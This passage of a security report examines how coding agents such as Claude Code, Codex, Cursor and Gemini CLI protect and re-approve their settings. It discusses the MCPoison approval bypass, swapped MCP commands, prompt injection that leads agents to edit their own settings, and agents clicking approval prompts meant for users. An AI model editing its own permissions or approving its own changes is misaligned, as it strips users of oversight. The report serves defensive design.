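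Each vendor's list also leaves out some other vendors' settings. Anthropic's published list includes VS Code's project folder, which covers Copilot's project settings there, but it doesn't name the folders of Codex, Cursor or Gemini CLI. OpenAI's list of default protections covers Codex's own folders and Git's. In Claude Code and Codex, someone who uses several agents can partly fill this gap by adding the other agents' folders to the paths where sandboxed commands may not write. It would help if vendors shared one list.

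### Protection from outside the agent

MITRE requires the part of a system that controls access to check every access, follow its policy correctly, and be safe from unauthorised changes. An agent that can run any shell command under the user's account threatens the last requirement. If the user marks a settings file as read-only, the agent can remove the mark because it has the same rights over the file as the user. A check inside the agent's editing tool doesn't help either if a script can write the file directly.

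The operating system can enforce a sandbox's rules because a command inside the sandbox can't change them, but each exemption weakens that protection. Anthropic warns that a command the user exempts runs with the user's full access. If that command runs a script from the project folder, the agent can edit the script first. Exempting one build command may therefore give any code the agent writes the same full access.

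Sandboxing the agent also doesn't stop malware that started elsewhere, such as the worms that added hooks to developers' settings. Stopping those would require an operating system that controls which program may change which settings.

Apple faced a similar problem with macOS, which keeps a database of the privacy permissions a user has granted, such as which applications may control the computer through its accessibility features. Programs with administrator rights could once edit this database directly. Dropbox's Mac application asked for the administrator's password, then edited the database to give itself accessibility access without the user switching it on in the system settings. In 2016, macOS Sierra put the system-wide database under System Integrity Protection, which stops even programs with full administrator rights from changing protected files.

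This also stopped administrators from using scripts to set permissions on their organisation's computers. In 2018, macOS Mojave let them set many of these permissions through device management instead, which works much like managed settings for agents.

Microsoft found that a program could bypass the protection on the macOS permissions database by changing where the system looked for a user's home folder. macOS would then read a different database, containing permissions the attacker had chosen. Apple fixed the flaw in December 2021. An agent's vendor has to protect the location of the settings file as carefully as the file itself.

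## Should approval lapse when the approved settings change?

Write protection deals with changes that an agent makes itself. A project's settings also change when a colleague edits them and the user downloads the new version, and teams want to be able to share changes this way. The user approved the old settings, so the agent's software needs a rule for whether that approval covers the new ones.

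Assuming that approval still holds after the settings change is a mistake known as time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something once and relies on the result later, when the thing may have changed. Mindgard explains that with a coding agent, the check is the user's approval, the use is when the agent starts a saved command, and the gap is every session after the first. An attacker may therefore have months to swap the approved command for another.

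### How Cursor approved a name

In the summer of 2025, Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server that a project defined, but tied the approval only to the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this flaw, which the Check Point researchers called MCPoison.

1. Someone with write access to a shared repository adds an MCP server with a harmless command, such as one that prints a message.
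2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the approval prompt and accepts.
3. The attacker keeps the server's name but replaces its command.
4. The next time the colleague downloads the changes or reopens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt. It runs again whenever the project opens.

Reading the prompt carefully would not have helped the colleague, because the command was harmless when they approved it.

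To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs write access either to a branch the victim uses or to files on the victim's machine, according to the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). That requirement partly explains why the flaw's severity score is 7.2, compared with 8.6 for CurXecute. An agent that follows planted text might write to the victim's local files for the attacker.

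Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning it in the release notes. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an MCP entry, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again. They tested only the editor, so it is unclear whether the command-line version that Adversa AI examined also asks again after a change.

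### Three vendors that declined to change it

In February 2026 Mindgard reported the same weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Once a user had trusted a folder, each agent loaded later changes to its settings without asking, including new commands for starting MCP servers. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit this in Claude Code, all through files in the repository. In Codex, a project's file could also influence the sandbox, the approval policy and the model provider, so a later commit might loosen the agent's limits as well as start a program.

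Belt's *MCP Config Swap* describes how this worked for Claude Code's MCP servers. The approval prompt showed the server's command and arguments, but Claude Code, like Cursor, saved only the server's name. If the user had chosen to approve all of a project's servers, an attacker could also add servers under new names.

None of the vendors disputed the behaviour, but all three closed Mindgard's reports without treating it as a vulnerability:

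- Anthropic's position was that trusting a project includes trusting what it will contain later, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review. It also told Belt that anyone who can change a project's MCP file already has significant trust within the project.
- OpenAI's reviewer replied that the user had already trusted the repository and that asking again after changes could cause approval fatigue. If several tools each asked about changes, users could face overlapping prompts.
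- Google classed the behaviour as intended.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Anthropic's reply to Belt is the hardest to answer. A colleague who can change the MCP file can usually also change the tests and build scripts, so a developer who runs the tests after every download would run any hostile code in them anyway. Another approval prompt when the settings change gives that developer little extra protection. The prompt helps more when someone downloads a branch only to read it, because nothing else in the branch would run.

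The argument also assumes that the change came from someone with access to the repository. When an agent follows planted text and edits the project's settings on the user's own machine, the attacker may not have that access. Code review won't catch the edit, because it hasn't been committed and the next session will load it before any reviewer sees it.

Even for committed changes, review is a weak safeguard. Mindgard gives the example of a one-word change to a server's command in a pull request of forty files. A reviewer who downloads the branch into a trusted folder and opens an agent there runs the new settings before finishing the review. Some of the malicious commits in the Miasma campaign came too fast for anyone to review. Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, a shorter account of the Cursor flaw, recommends reviewing MCP files and limiting who can change them. Both are sensible, but limiting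 access fails if an attacker steals an authorised account.

Whether users agreed to a project's future contents depends partly on the dialog's wording. Claude Code asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust", as Help Net Security reports it. Mindgard argues that users answer about the files in front of them and don't mean to approve commits from future contributors. That seems likely, though Mindgard offers no user study, and someone could reasonably understand "project" as something that changes over time. The vendors' case is weaker where the dialog is more specific. Gemini CLI lists the project's servers, and Claude Code's server prompt showed a command. It makes little sense to ask users to judge one command and then apply their answer to a different one.

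Mindgard adds that if users checked every settings file after every download, they wouldn't need a trust dialog. In response to concerns about approval fatigue, it says the prompts would be rare because MCP entries and hooks often stay the same for months. It gives no measurements, and the claim is less convincing for a team developing its own MCP server.

Mindgard also cites other products to show that renewed approval is practical. Cursor is a good example. GitHub's rules for automated workflows are a weaker one, because the passage Mindgard quotes concerns pull requests from outside contributors' copies of a repository, whereas the attacker in Mindgard's scenario can commit to the repository directly.

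Its remaining example, VS Code, no longer works the way Mindgard describes. Mindgard quotes documentation that required users to confirm trust whenever they added an MCP server to a project or changed its configuration. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* now describes much the same model that Mindgard criticises, in which a project's MCP servers inherit the trust given to the folder and can start without a separate prompt. It tells users to review the configuration themselves, including changes made by others.

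### What each product does now

OpenAI requires renewed approval for changed hooks, despite its concern about fatigue. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex began hashing each hook's exact definition in version 0.129.0 and added a full review screen at startup in version 0.131.0. OpenAI's *Hooks* confirms that Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, unless the hook comes from an administrator. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a similar check, which gives a warning before a hook runs if its name or command has changed.

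| Product and setting | What the approval covers | After a change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor's editor, MCP servers | The whole entry | Asks again |
| Codex, hooks | The exact definition | Skips the hook until the user reviews it |
| Codex, MCP servers | The folder | Starts the new command |
| Gemini CLI, hooks | The name and command | Warns the user first |
| Gemini CLI, MCP servers | The folder | Starts the new command |
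| Claude Code, MCP servers | The server's name | Starts the new command |
| VS Code, a project's MCP servers | The folder | Can start the server without a separate prompt |

The rows for MCP servers in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code come from Mindgard's and Belt's tests, so later versions may behave differently. Datadog found in August 2026 that Codex still started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents a command that resets a project's server approvals, but describes no automatic reset. A HostTracker guide for users suggests running that command after a change to approve the servers again, but the user has to know about the change.

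There seems to be little reason to require a new approval for a changed hook but not for a changed MCP server. Both are saved commands that the agent's software starts automatically, and Datadog turned to MCP servers because Codex required a second review for hooks.

Anthropic has made one small move in the same direction. Since 9 November 2026, someone who starts Claude Code's remote-control mode can supply one settings file that applies to every session it opens. If the file changes, Claude Code starts no new sessions until the user restarts that mode. Anthropic removed an approval prompt on 31 October for settings that an organisation sends from Anthropic's server, and Claude Code now refuses a stored copy of those settings if it fails verification. That is reasonable because the main concern with an administrator's settings is whether they really came from the administrator.

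### How to tie approval to content

Mindgard's remedy relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The agent would use it as follows:

1. When the user approves the settings, compute a fingerprint of each relevant file and of every script those files call.
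2. Store the fingerprints with the approval.
3. At each start, before running anything from the project, compute the fingerprints again and compare them.
4. If something differs, pause and show the old and new versions, along with who committed the change.
5. Ask again. If the user accepts, save the new fingerprints. If not, don't start the affected hook or server.

The agent can't recover the old text from a fingerprint, so it also needs a copy to show what changed. The approval prompt should point out uncommitted changes, which deserve suspicion because an injected edit may have no commit behind it.

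The stored approval needs the same write protection as the settings. Belt found Claude Code's list of approved servers in a settings file in the project folder. If the fingerprints were stored there too, an agent that could edit both files could change a command and approve the change.

Comparing fingerprints only at the start of a session would miss changes that take effect immediately, as in the Copilot attack. The agent has to compare the fingerprint whenever it loads a setting and then use the copy it checked. If it reads the file again to get the command, someone could change the file between the two readings, and the agent would run a command it hadn't checked.

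Cursor's fix prompts for approval again even when the only change is an added space. An agent could avoid these needless prompts by comparing values instead of raw text, but it would have to compare every value that matters. Belt suggests the command, arguments, environment variables, address and server type. That list is too short for VS Code, where an entry can also name a working directory and a file of environment variables, according to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*. Comparing the whole entry and ignoring only formatting is safer.

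A small open-source agent documented on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, already works roughly this way. It treats a server as approved only while the stored fingerprint matches the current configuration. When the configuration changes, permission to call the server's tools without asking also lapses. Rejections lapse after a change too, which seems less useful because an attacker could keep making small changes until the user gave in. Claude Code identifies rejected servers by name, which is better for refusals.

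#### When the agent skips a changed hook

Refusing to run unapproved settings can also cause problems. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running* describes a user whose project hook silently failed to run in the desktop app, even though they had trusted the project. They had to open the command-line version to review the hook. Codex has an option that skips hook review for a single run, but Aident warns against using it as a permanent fix. A clear message in the desktop app would have made that option less tempting.

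Some hooks are also safeguards. OpenAI suggests using one to stop people from pasting API keys into prompts. If Codex skips that hook after it changes, the session runs without the check. A team that depends on such a hook should have an administrator install it, because Codex trusts managed hooks without asking the user.

Unattended runs need a different rule, since nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. Claude Code currently loads a project's MCP servers in these runs without approval, unless the user excludes them. With fingerprints, it could load only the versions someone had already approved.

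### How many extra prompts would this cause?

Asking for approval again adds at most one prompt each time the user starts the agent, and only if the settings have changed since the last start. The figures below are illustrative and assume 230 working days a year, with at most one change a day. The last column assumes three agents that each check their own settings, with every change affecting all three.

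| Illustrative project | Extra prompts a year, one agent | Extra prompts a year, three agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Settings change twice a year | 2 | 6 |
| Settings change every working day, agent opened daily | 230 | 690 |
| Settings change every working day, agent opened weekly | 46 | 138 |
| Settings change every working day, but only one change in ten affects a grant | 23 | 69 |

If the developer already answers 20 approval prompts a day, or 4,600 a year, the stable project adds about 0.04% to that total and the project that changes daily adds 5%. OpenAI's worry about fatigue has little force for the stable project, but people may start accepting a daily prompt about settings out of habit.

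The fingerprint is most likely to change daily when it includes scripts that the team is still writing. VS Code has a development mode that restarts an MCP server whenever its source files change, and asking for approval after every edit would make that mode almost useless. The agent could let the user exempt a server they are developing, as long as the exemption covers only that server and the agent runs it in a sandbox.

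The overlap between tools is also a drawback, as Mindgard concedes. Vendors could reduce it by sharing one record of approvals, though a flaw in that record would then affect every agent that used it.

### What a matching fingerprint can miss

A fingerprint shows only that the text it covers hasn't changed. Codex's check covers a hook's definition but not the script the hook calls, so a colleague could rewrite the script without triggering a review. Mindgard's version would include the script but would still miss anything the script downloads when it runs.

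The same problem affects packages. Microsoft's sample configuration for a browser-automation server specifies the latest version, so the code can change while the entry stays the same. Belt points out that an attacker who published a malicious version of such a package would need no new approval. Naming an exact version helps because an update then changes the entry, which triggers a new approval prompt. The package's dependencies may still change unless the team also pins their versions.

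With a remote MCP server, the user's machine stores only the server's address. According to Anthropic, a server can change the tools it offers while connected, and Claude Code then fetches the new list automatically. An agent could also fingerprint the tool descriptions, but it could not fingerprint the program running on the remote server.

Settings can also affect programs they don't mention. Datadog used a project setting to change where Claude Code looked for programs, so that it ran a file from the repository instead of Git. A user who approved that setting would get no warning if the file later changed. Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code for Windows has ignored relative locations when it looks for programs, which should block that version of the attack on Windows. Datadog doubts that a list of dangerous variables could ever be complete, because any program can define dangerous variables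 of its own.

The user may also approve the new version without reading it. The agent then saves a fingerprint of the attacker's settings and doesn't ask again.

### Approvals that expire

Making approval lapse after a fixed time is a poor substitute for checking whether the settings have changed. If approval lasted 30 days, the user would get about 12 prompts a year for each project they use regularly, compared with two from fingerprints in the project that changes twice a year. A malicious change that arrived at a random moment would still run for an average of 15 days before the user was asked about it.

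Time-limited approval works better as a supplement to fingerprinting, because it also covers changes a fingerprint can't detect, such as a remote server getting a new owner. Session-only grants are the shortest form of time-limited approval. Using them for every MCP server would mean 230 prompts a year for a project opened daily, nearly all of them about settings that hadn't changed. But session-only grants suit an unusual permission needed for one task, such as letting the agent edit its own settings folder.

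Limiting approval to a session works only if it's clear when the session ends. In VS Code, an approval for the current session can still apply when the user resumes that session later, and closing the window doesn't withdraw it. Microsoft recommends one-time approval when the user is unsure.

A less disruptive option is to let an approval expire only after the user has not worked on a project for some time, perhaps 90 days. Someone who works on the project every week would never see the extra prompt, but it would appear for someone returning after a year, who may no longer know who can change the project's settings.

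## How can a user know that a confirmation is real and says what will happen?

Write protection and renewed approval often come down to a prompt that asks the user about a settings change. The prompt is useful only if it meets three requirements:

- The request comes from the system. A program that can imitate the prompt might trick the user into giving away a password.
- The answer comes from the person. If the agent or some malware can press the button, the approval proves nothing.
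- The text states the true effect. Otherwise the user may approve a change they would have refused.

A confirmation can be real without saying what will happen, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the Claude Code dialog that omitted hooks came from the right program and a person answered it, but nobody could tell from its text that a command would run immediately.

### The trusted path

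On the shared terminals of the 1970s and 1980s, someone could leave a fake login screen running, and the next person would type their password into it. The Orange Book (1985), the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers, addressed this with the trusted path. This channel connects a person at a terminal directly to the part of the system that enforces security. Only the person or that part of the system can open it, and untrusted software can't imitate it.

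In the Orange Book's ranking of systems, class B2 requires a trusted path only for logging in, and only the user can open it. From class B3 upwards, the path must also cover other moments when the user has to be sure of reaching the real system, such as a change to their security level, and the system may open it too. Widening an agent's permissions is more like changing a security level than logging in, so the B3 requirement is the better model for agents.

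The same criteria require the system to notify users immediately when their security level changes during a session. A similar rule for agents would require the software to announce every expansion of the agent's permissions, whatever the cause. Users would then at least learn that auto-approve mode had turned on, even if no prompt had appeared.

### A key combination that programs can't intercept

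A secure attention key is a key combination that only the operating system can receive, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows. Someone who presses it before signing in therefore knows that the next screen comes from Windows. Ordinary programs can't simulate the key combination either, although an administrator can make an exception for remote-access and accessibility software.

This protection depends on the user remembering to press Ctrl+Alt+Del. A fake sign-in screen can leave out the request to press the keys, and the user then has to notice that it is missing. Windows has a policy that makes people press the keys before entering a password for an administrative task, but it is off by default. Most home computers don't ask for the keys at sign-in.

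### How Windows asks for administrator rights

User Account Control (UAC) is the part of Windows that asks before a program gets administrator rights, which Microsoft calls elevation. It doesn't rely on the user to open the trusted path, because Windows opens it. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes the procedure, which for someone with an administrator account looks roughly like this:

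| What happens | What it prevents |
| :- | :- |
| At sign-in, Windows creates two access tokens (records of what the account may do) and starts ordinary programs with the weaker one | A program getting administrator rights merely because an administrator opened it |
| When a program needs the stronger token, Windows refuses to start it directly and passes the request to a system service | A program raising its own rights |
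| Windows checks who published the program and colours the prompt, with yellow for unsigned or untrusted programs | An unsigned program passing as one from a verified publisher |
| Windows dims the screen and switches to the secure desktop, a separate desktop that only Windows processes can use | Other programs covering the prompt or pressing its buttons |
| The user chooses Yes or No, and the program waits for the answer | The program going ahead while the user is still reading |
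| After a Yes, the service starts the program with the stronger token, and Windows returns to the normal desktop | Approval of one program raising the rights of everything else already running |

Showing the prompt on a separate desktop helps stop malware from tricking the user into clicking Allow. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, the reference page for the secure desktop setting, explains that malware on the ordinary desktop can hide the real mouse pointer and draw a fake one slightly to the side. The user then sees the pointer in a harmless place while the real one is on the Allow button.

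Microsoft acknowledges that malware can still imitate the secure desktop. But clicking Yes on the imitation does nothing, because only Windows can issue the stronger token, so the user doesn't have to spot the fake. The user does have to spot it when the prompt asks for a password, because a fake can collect the password. Microsoft says that the password alone still wouldn't give the malware administrator rights, because other protections limit how the malware can use it.

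UAC is much weaker at telling the user what an approval will do. The prompt identifies a program and its publisher, but the user has to guess what the program will do with its new rights. Any other program that it starts also inherits those rights. A user who approves an installer is therefore trusting the publisher rather than agreeing to a known set of changes.

People can also turn off the secure desktop. According to Microsoft's *UAC Architecture*, one of UAC's four notification levels keeps the prompt but doesn't dim the desktop, and Microsoft recommends it only where dimming takes a long time. At the lowest level, Windows approves administrators' requests without a prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation for accessibility programs describes a policy that lets these programs turn off the secure desktop automatically for prompts to standard users, so that someone giving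 remote help can see the prompt.

### What Microsoft doesn't promise

Microsoft has said since Windows Vista that UAC is not a security boundary, meaning a separation it commits to defending. Neowin's *Microsoft*, a news report from that period, quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as saying that possible ways around UAC, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". He explained that Microsoft had left openings on purpose to keep existing applications working and Windows easy to use.

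That position hasn't changed. Microsoft's servicing criteria, last revised in May 2026, list UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, one that adds protection but may have limits by design. By default, Microsoft won't issue a security update to close a way around UAC, and it pays no bounty to people who report one. It intends to fix flaws that let one user account tamper with another's data, or let an attacker impersonate someone through Windows Hello, the sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN.

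Most of these warnings are about programs that get administrator rights without showing the prompt, rather than programs that fake it, so the secure desktop may still protect the prompt well. But a user who sees no prompt can't conclude that no program has gained administrator rights.

The colours of the Windows User Account Control (UAC) prompt are a smaller problem. In eWeek's *Microsoft*, the researcher Whitehouse warned that people come to trust a prompt because of its colour, so an attacker who can influence the colour can mislead them. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that UAC gives customers information to make an informed decision, but that no software is completely secure.

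Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a stricter replacement that asks for a Windows Hello check before every administrative task. It then runs the program under a hidden, separate account and discards the administrator token when the program ends. This should make it harder for malware in the user's own account to interfere with the program.

Microsoft seems to have weakened its commitment to this feature. Its documentation called the feature a new security boundary and promised to fix reported flaws. Microsoft withdrew the feature after a first release in October 2025, and by September 2026 was rolling it out again, switched off by default. Brink's tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, gives what appears to be the text of the new release note, which states that the feature "isn't classified as a formal security boundary",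 though the tutorial also still contains the older promise. An agent vendor therefore shouldn't assume that Microsoft will treat every way around the feature as a flaw to fix.

### Do people notice when the trusted path is missing?

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). They asked 67 bank customers to carry out ordinary online banking tasks in a laboratory. Some used their own accounts, while others played the part of a customer with an account supplied for the study. At successive logins, the researchers removed signs that the site was safe and recorded who still entered a password:

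1. They removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. Nobody withheld their password.
2. They removed the picture that each customer had chosen in order to recognise the bank's real site, and put a notice about an upgrade in its place. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway.
3. They replaced the login page with a browser warning about the site's security certificate. Even then, 8 of 22 people using their own accounts continued and entered their passwords.

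The picture is a simple kind of trusted path, since a fake site shouldn't know which one the customer chose. Almost everyone ignored its absence. People playing a role were less careful than those using their own accounts, so the results for real accounts are more informative. The upgrade notice gave people an explanation for the missing picture, but a real attacker could show a similar notice.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested imitations of operating-system prompts in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012). They recruited 504 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and told them the job was to review games on several websites. The third site supposedly needed extra software, Silverlight on Windows or QuickTime on Mac. It then displayed a copy of the window that the participant's operating system uses to ask for a password.

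With the most effective versions of the fake, over 20% of participants entered a password that they later admitted was the real one for their computer. Others may have done the same but been too embarrassed to admit it. Most participants did not fall for the fake, but many of those who refused hadn't recognised it. Participants more often reported worrying about installing legitimate software than suspecting that someone was trying to steal their password.

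Web browsers and operating systems have changed a lot since these experiments, and neither experiment involved an agent. They are still strong evidence against any design that needs users to notice a missing picture, an unusual border or the lack of a request to press Ctrl+Alt+Del. UAC's plain Yes or No prompt limits the harm from fake prompts better than a password prompt does, because a user who falls for an imitation gives the attacker nothing to reuse.

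### Letting the user's action be the permission

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposes a way to avoid many permission prompts. The operating system supplies buttons that an application can place in its own window. A chat program might include the system's camera button. When the user clicks it, the system gives the program access to the camera for that purpose. The program chooses where the button goes but can't alter its appearance, cover it or click it.

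The user's click both requests and permits the action, so the system doesn't need to ask separately. The click's meaning is also fairly clear, because people know what a camera button does. Roesner and colleagues built a research prototype, and ordinary products now have similar controls. Since iOS 16, for instance, iPhone apps have been able to include a paste button supplied by the system, and tapping it lets the app read the clipboard without a further prompt.

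This idea is useful for an agent's settings mainly because the user has to start the change. If someone wants to let the agent run tests without asking, they open a settings page and add the rule there. The agent can't prompt the user to approve the change, so text planted in a web page can't make a prompt appear while the user is busy with something else. Planted text could still lead the agent to recommend the change in conversation, but the user would then have to make it on the settings page.

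The approach suits permissions with one obvious meaning, such as camera access, better than hooks or MCP servers. A button that adds a hook could start any program, so the user would still need to see the command.

### Signing the text that the user saw

Android Protected Confirmation goes further towards tying the answer to a stated effect. Google introduced it with Android 9 in 2018 for actions such as sending money. It works in these steps:

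1. An app supplies a short statement, such as the amount and the recipient of a payment.
2. A protected part of the phone, separate from the main Android system, takes over the screen and displays the statement.
3. The user confirms by pressing a physical button.
4. The protected part signs the statement with a cryptographic key that it won't use for this purpose without the confirmation.
5. The bank's server checks the signature and carries out the payment only if it matches the signed statement.

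Malware that controls the rest of Android can't forge the signature or display one amount while the user signs another. But the protected part doesn't check whether the statement is true. If an app asked the user to confirm a harmless update and the server then did something else, the signature would still be valid, but it wouldn't show that the user had approved what the server did. The program that carries out the action has to check that the action matches the signed words.

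Phone makers don't have to support the feature, so an app must check for it and have another method ready. Coding agents also usually run on laptops or servers, so the feature is a poor sole defence for them.

#### Confirming on another device

Since 2019, European Union payment rules have required a similar link between what a customer approves and what the bank does. When someone makes a remote electronic payment, the bank's authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee, and it stops working if either changes. Many customers see and approve both details in a banking app on their phone, so malware on the laptop where they started the payment can't change the details unnoticed.

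Touching a security key that plugs into a computer shows that someone is present, but most keys have no screen, so the person relies on the computer to show what the touch will approve.

A confirmation screen isn't enough if users can't understand its text. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Its staff approved the transfer on genuine, separate hardware devices, but they didn't know what they were signing. The attackers had tampered with the web interface that described the transaction, and the devices didn't show its effect in a form people could easily check.

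### Approval prompts inside a terminal

A coding agent that runs in a terminal shows its approval prompts as text in the same window as test output, file contents and its own messages. No part of the screen is reserved for the prompts, and ordinary programs can use the same colours, lines and symbols as the agent. The prompts therefore fall far short of being "unmistakably distinguishable", which the Orange Book requires.

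A completely fake confirmation may not be the main danger. If a program prints text that looks like a prompt and the user answers Yes, the agent's software grants nothing, because it didn't issue the prompt. A fake UAC consent prompt achieves little for the same reason. A fake confirmation becomes dangerous when it requests a password or an API key, or gets the user to type an answer that the agent will treat as an instruction.

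A genuine prompt with misleading text around it seems harder to defend against than a fake one. An agent usually gives a reason for an action, and the model writes that reason after reading the task's material. If the material contains planted text, the model may repeat the attacker's version of events, and the user then sees a real prompt below a plausible but false reason. A prompt about a settings change should therefore take its description from the proposed change itself. It should leave out any text the model wrote, or at least clearly label that text as the model's.

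Even a confirmation that shows the exact action can mislead people. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) found that coding agents' approval prompts did not show the destination of a write. One vendor, Anthropic, now shows the destination in Claude Code.

Moving the prompt from the terminal to a separate window would stop ordinary program output from blending into it. But any other program running under the user's account can open a window too, so this alone doesn't create a trusted path.

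### When the agent can press the button

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. An agent that can click anywhere might click Allow on an approval prompt meant for the user. It could do this without trying to deceive anyone, simply by treating the prompt as another window to get past to finish its task.

Windows restricts what programs with lower privileges can do to the windows of programs with higher ones, according to Microsoft's documentation for accessibility programs. But a coding agent and its approval prompt normally run with the same privileges, so this restriction doesn't protect the prompt from the agent. Showing the prompt on the secure desktop does, because the agent doesn't run there and can't send clicks to it.

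Apple has dealt with the same problem in macOS, where software could once simulate clicks on security prompts. macOS Mojave began blocking these clicks in 2018, but the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported in 2019 that malware could still simulate them because Apple had exempted some older applications. A complete ban is difficult because accessibility tools need to operate the screen on a person's behalf.

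Requiring a fingerprint or a face is a stronger check that a person has answered, since the agent has neither. A PIN is weaker if the agent can watch the user type it, although the secure desktop would prevent that. None of these checks improves the confirmation's text, and a person can touch a sensor as carelessly as they can click a button.

An agent on a remote server can't directly use the secure desktop or the sensor of the user's laptop, so a phone is the natural place to confirm a change. How much security the phone adds depends on who writes the message, because a phone that displays whatever the server sends will also display a false description from a compromised server.

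### What the MCP rules require

The Model Context Protocol has rules about consent for local servers. Its security guidance applies them to programs that offer "one-click" setup, where a user clicks a link or button to add a server. Before running anything, the program must:

- show the exact command in full, including its arguments
- make clear that the command runs code on the user's computer and could be dangerous
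- get the user's explicit approval
- let the user cancel

The guidance also recommends highlighting risky parts of the command, warning that the server has the same privileges as the program that starts it, and running the server in a sandbox.

These rules are sensible, especially the ban on shortening the command, since an attacker could otherwise put the harmful part at the end, where it would be cut off. But they are meant to make the text true, and they leave the other two requirements mostly to the vendor. A program could follow the rules and still show the full command in an ordinary window that a screen-controlling agent can click. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

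The wording about one-click setup also leaves a gap, because in the Cursor and Kiro attacks the agent wrote the server's entry into a settings file and nobody clicked a setup button. A vendor could cover these attacks as well as one-click setup by applying the same consent rules to every new entry, whatever its origin. Even when users see the exact command, they may not be able to tell what it will do, because a short command can start a long script or download a package.

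### What Windows offers for agents

Microsoft has begun to build some consent controls for agents into the operating system. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent workspace in which users can authorise an agent's actions, watch them and take over. The agent runs under its own account, so Windows can tell its actions apart from the user's.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview version in more detail. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can switch it on. When an agent needs files in six common folders, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads, Windows asks the user for consent. For each agent, the user can later choose permanent access, a prompt every time or no access. Windows also asks permission before letting an agent run agent connectors, which are MCP servers registered with Windows.

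Separate accounts are probably the most valuable part. Microsoft lists the boundaries between user accounts and between sign-in sessions, but not UAC, among those it intends to defend with security updates. An agent with its own account and session is therefore more firmly separated from the user's desktop than a coding agent in the user's terminal is. It also can't normally reach the rest of the user's profile folder, where many programs keep their settings.

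The consent is rather coarse, since one answer gives the agent both read and write access to all six folders. If a user keeps coding projects in Documents, the agent may be able to change the settings files inside them. Under Microsoft's own principles for agents, permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders meets none of these criteria. Microsoft said it would add finer controls during the preview.

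TechRadar's *'Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy'* reports that Microsoft is introducing per-app permissions across all Windows software. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Windows announcement that a forum reposted by October 2026, describes a way to contain agents through policies. Containment limits the damage from a bad approval, but users still need a reliable way to approve exceptions to the policy.

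### A sound confirmation for a settings change

Most parts of a good confirmation exist in one system or another, but no coding agent discussed here is known to combine them. The table lists what the whole procedure, or ceremony, would need.

| What the confirmation needs | What exists |
| :- | :- |
| Ordinary software detects a change to a grant and holds it back, whatever the model proposes | In part. Claude Code and Codex protect their own listed settings files, depending on the mode |
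| The prompt shows where the change will land and the full old and new values | In part. Claude Code shows the destination, and the MCP guidance requires the full command for one-click setup |
| Fixed wording states what the agent may do from now on, in which projects and for how long | Largely missing |
| The operating system displays the prompt where the agent can neither draw nor click | Yes for Windows administrator rights, but coding agents generally draw their own prompts |
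| The answer needs a fingerprint, a face or a separate device | Yes in Windows Hello and some payment systems, but not a usual step for agent settings |
| The software applies exactly what the user saw and asks again if it changes | In part. Codex does this for hooks and Cursor for MCP servers |
| The software records the change and tells the user that it took effect | In part. Microsoft calls for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, but Claude Code's allow rules don't record their origin |

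Fixed wording needs the most work, and it doesn't require new hardware or a new operating system. Suppose an agent tries to add an MCP server to the user's settings. A useful prompt would show that a named program will start with every session, in all of the user's projects, with full access to their files and without asking again, with the exact command underneath. A prompt that mentions only an edit to a settings file is accurate but of little use.

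The agent's software can produce this text from a template for each type of setting. For an endpoint change, the template would warn that the agent will send code and credentials to a different company, and show both addresses. For a new entry in the list of allowed commands, it would have to explain any wildcard, perhaps with examples of commands the wildcard covers. Some settings will be hard to describe, such as an environment variable whose effect depends on another program. Blocking the agent from changing those would be safer than showing a vague prompt.

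A vendor could already build much of this on Windows. It could store the agent's grants in a file that only administrators can change, and provide a small, signed program to edit it. When the agent proposed a change, Windows would show its elevation prompt on the secure desktop. That prompt would give only the program's name and publisher, so the program would then have to show the details of the change in its own window and ask the user to confirm again. Because the program would run with higher privileges than the agent, Windows would restrict the agent's ability to click in that window.

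Asking two questions for one change would be too much trouble for every shell command, but it is more reasonable for a change that may last for months, especially if users can still remove permissions without confirmation. It is still clumsy, and a single operating system prompt that could display a vendor's template would be better. The operating system would have to make sure that the template described the change truthfully, which is difficult for settings it doesn't understand.

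In an unattended session, the software should refuse the change or save it for later, and never treat silence as approval.

Malware that can edit the settings file directly could still skip the confirmation. The agent should therefore accept only grants that the confirming program has written or signed, and the signing key must be stored where the agent and the user's other programs can't access it.

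## Do people still read approval prompts after seeing hundreds of them?

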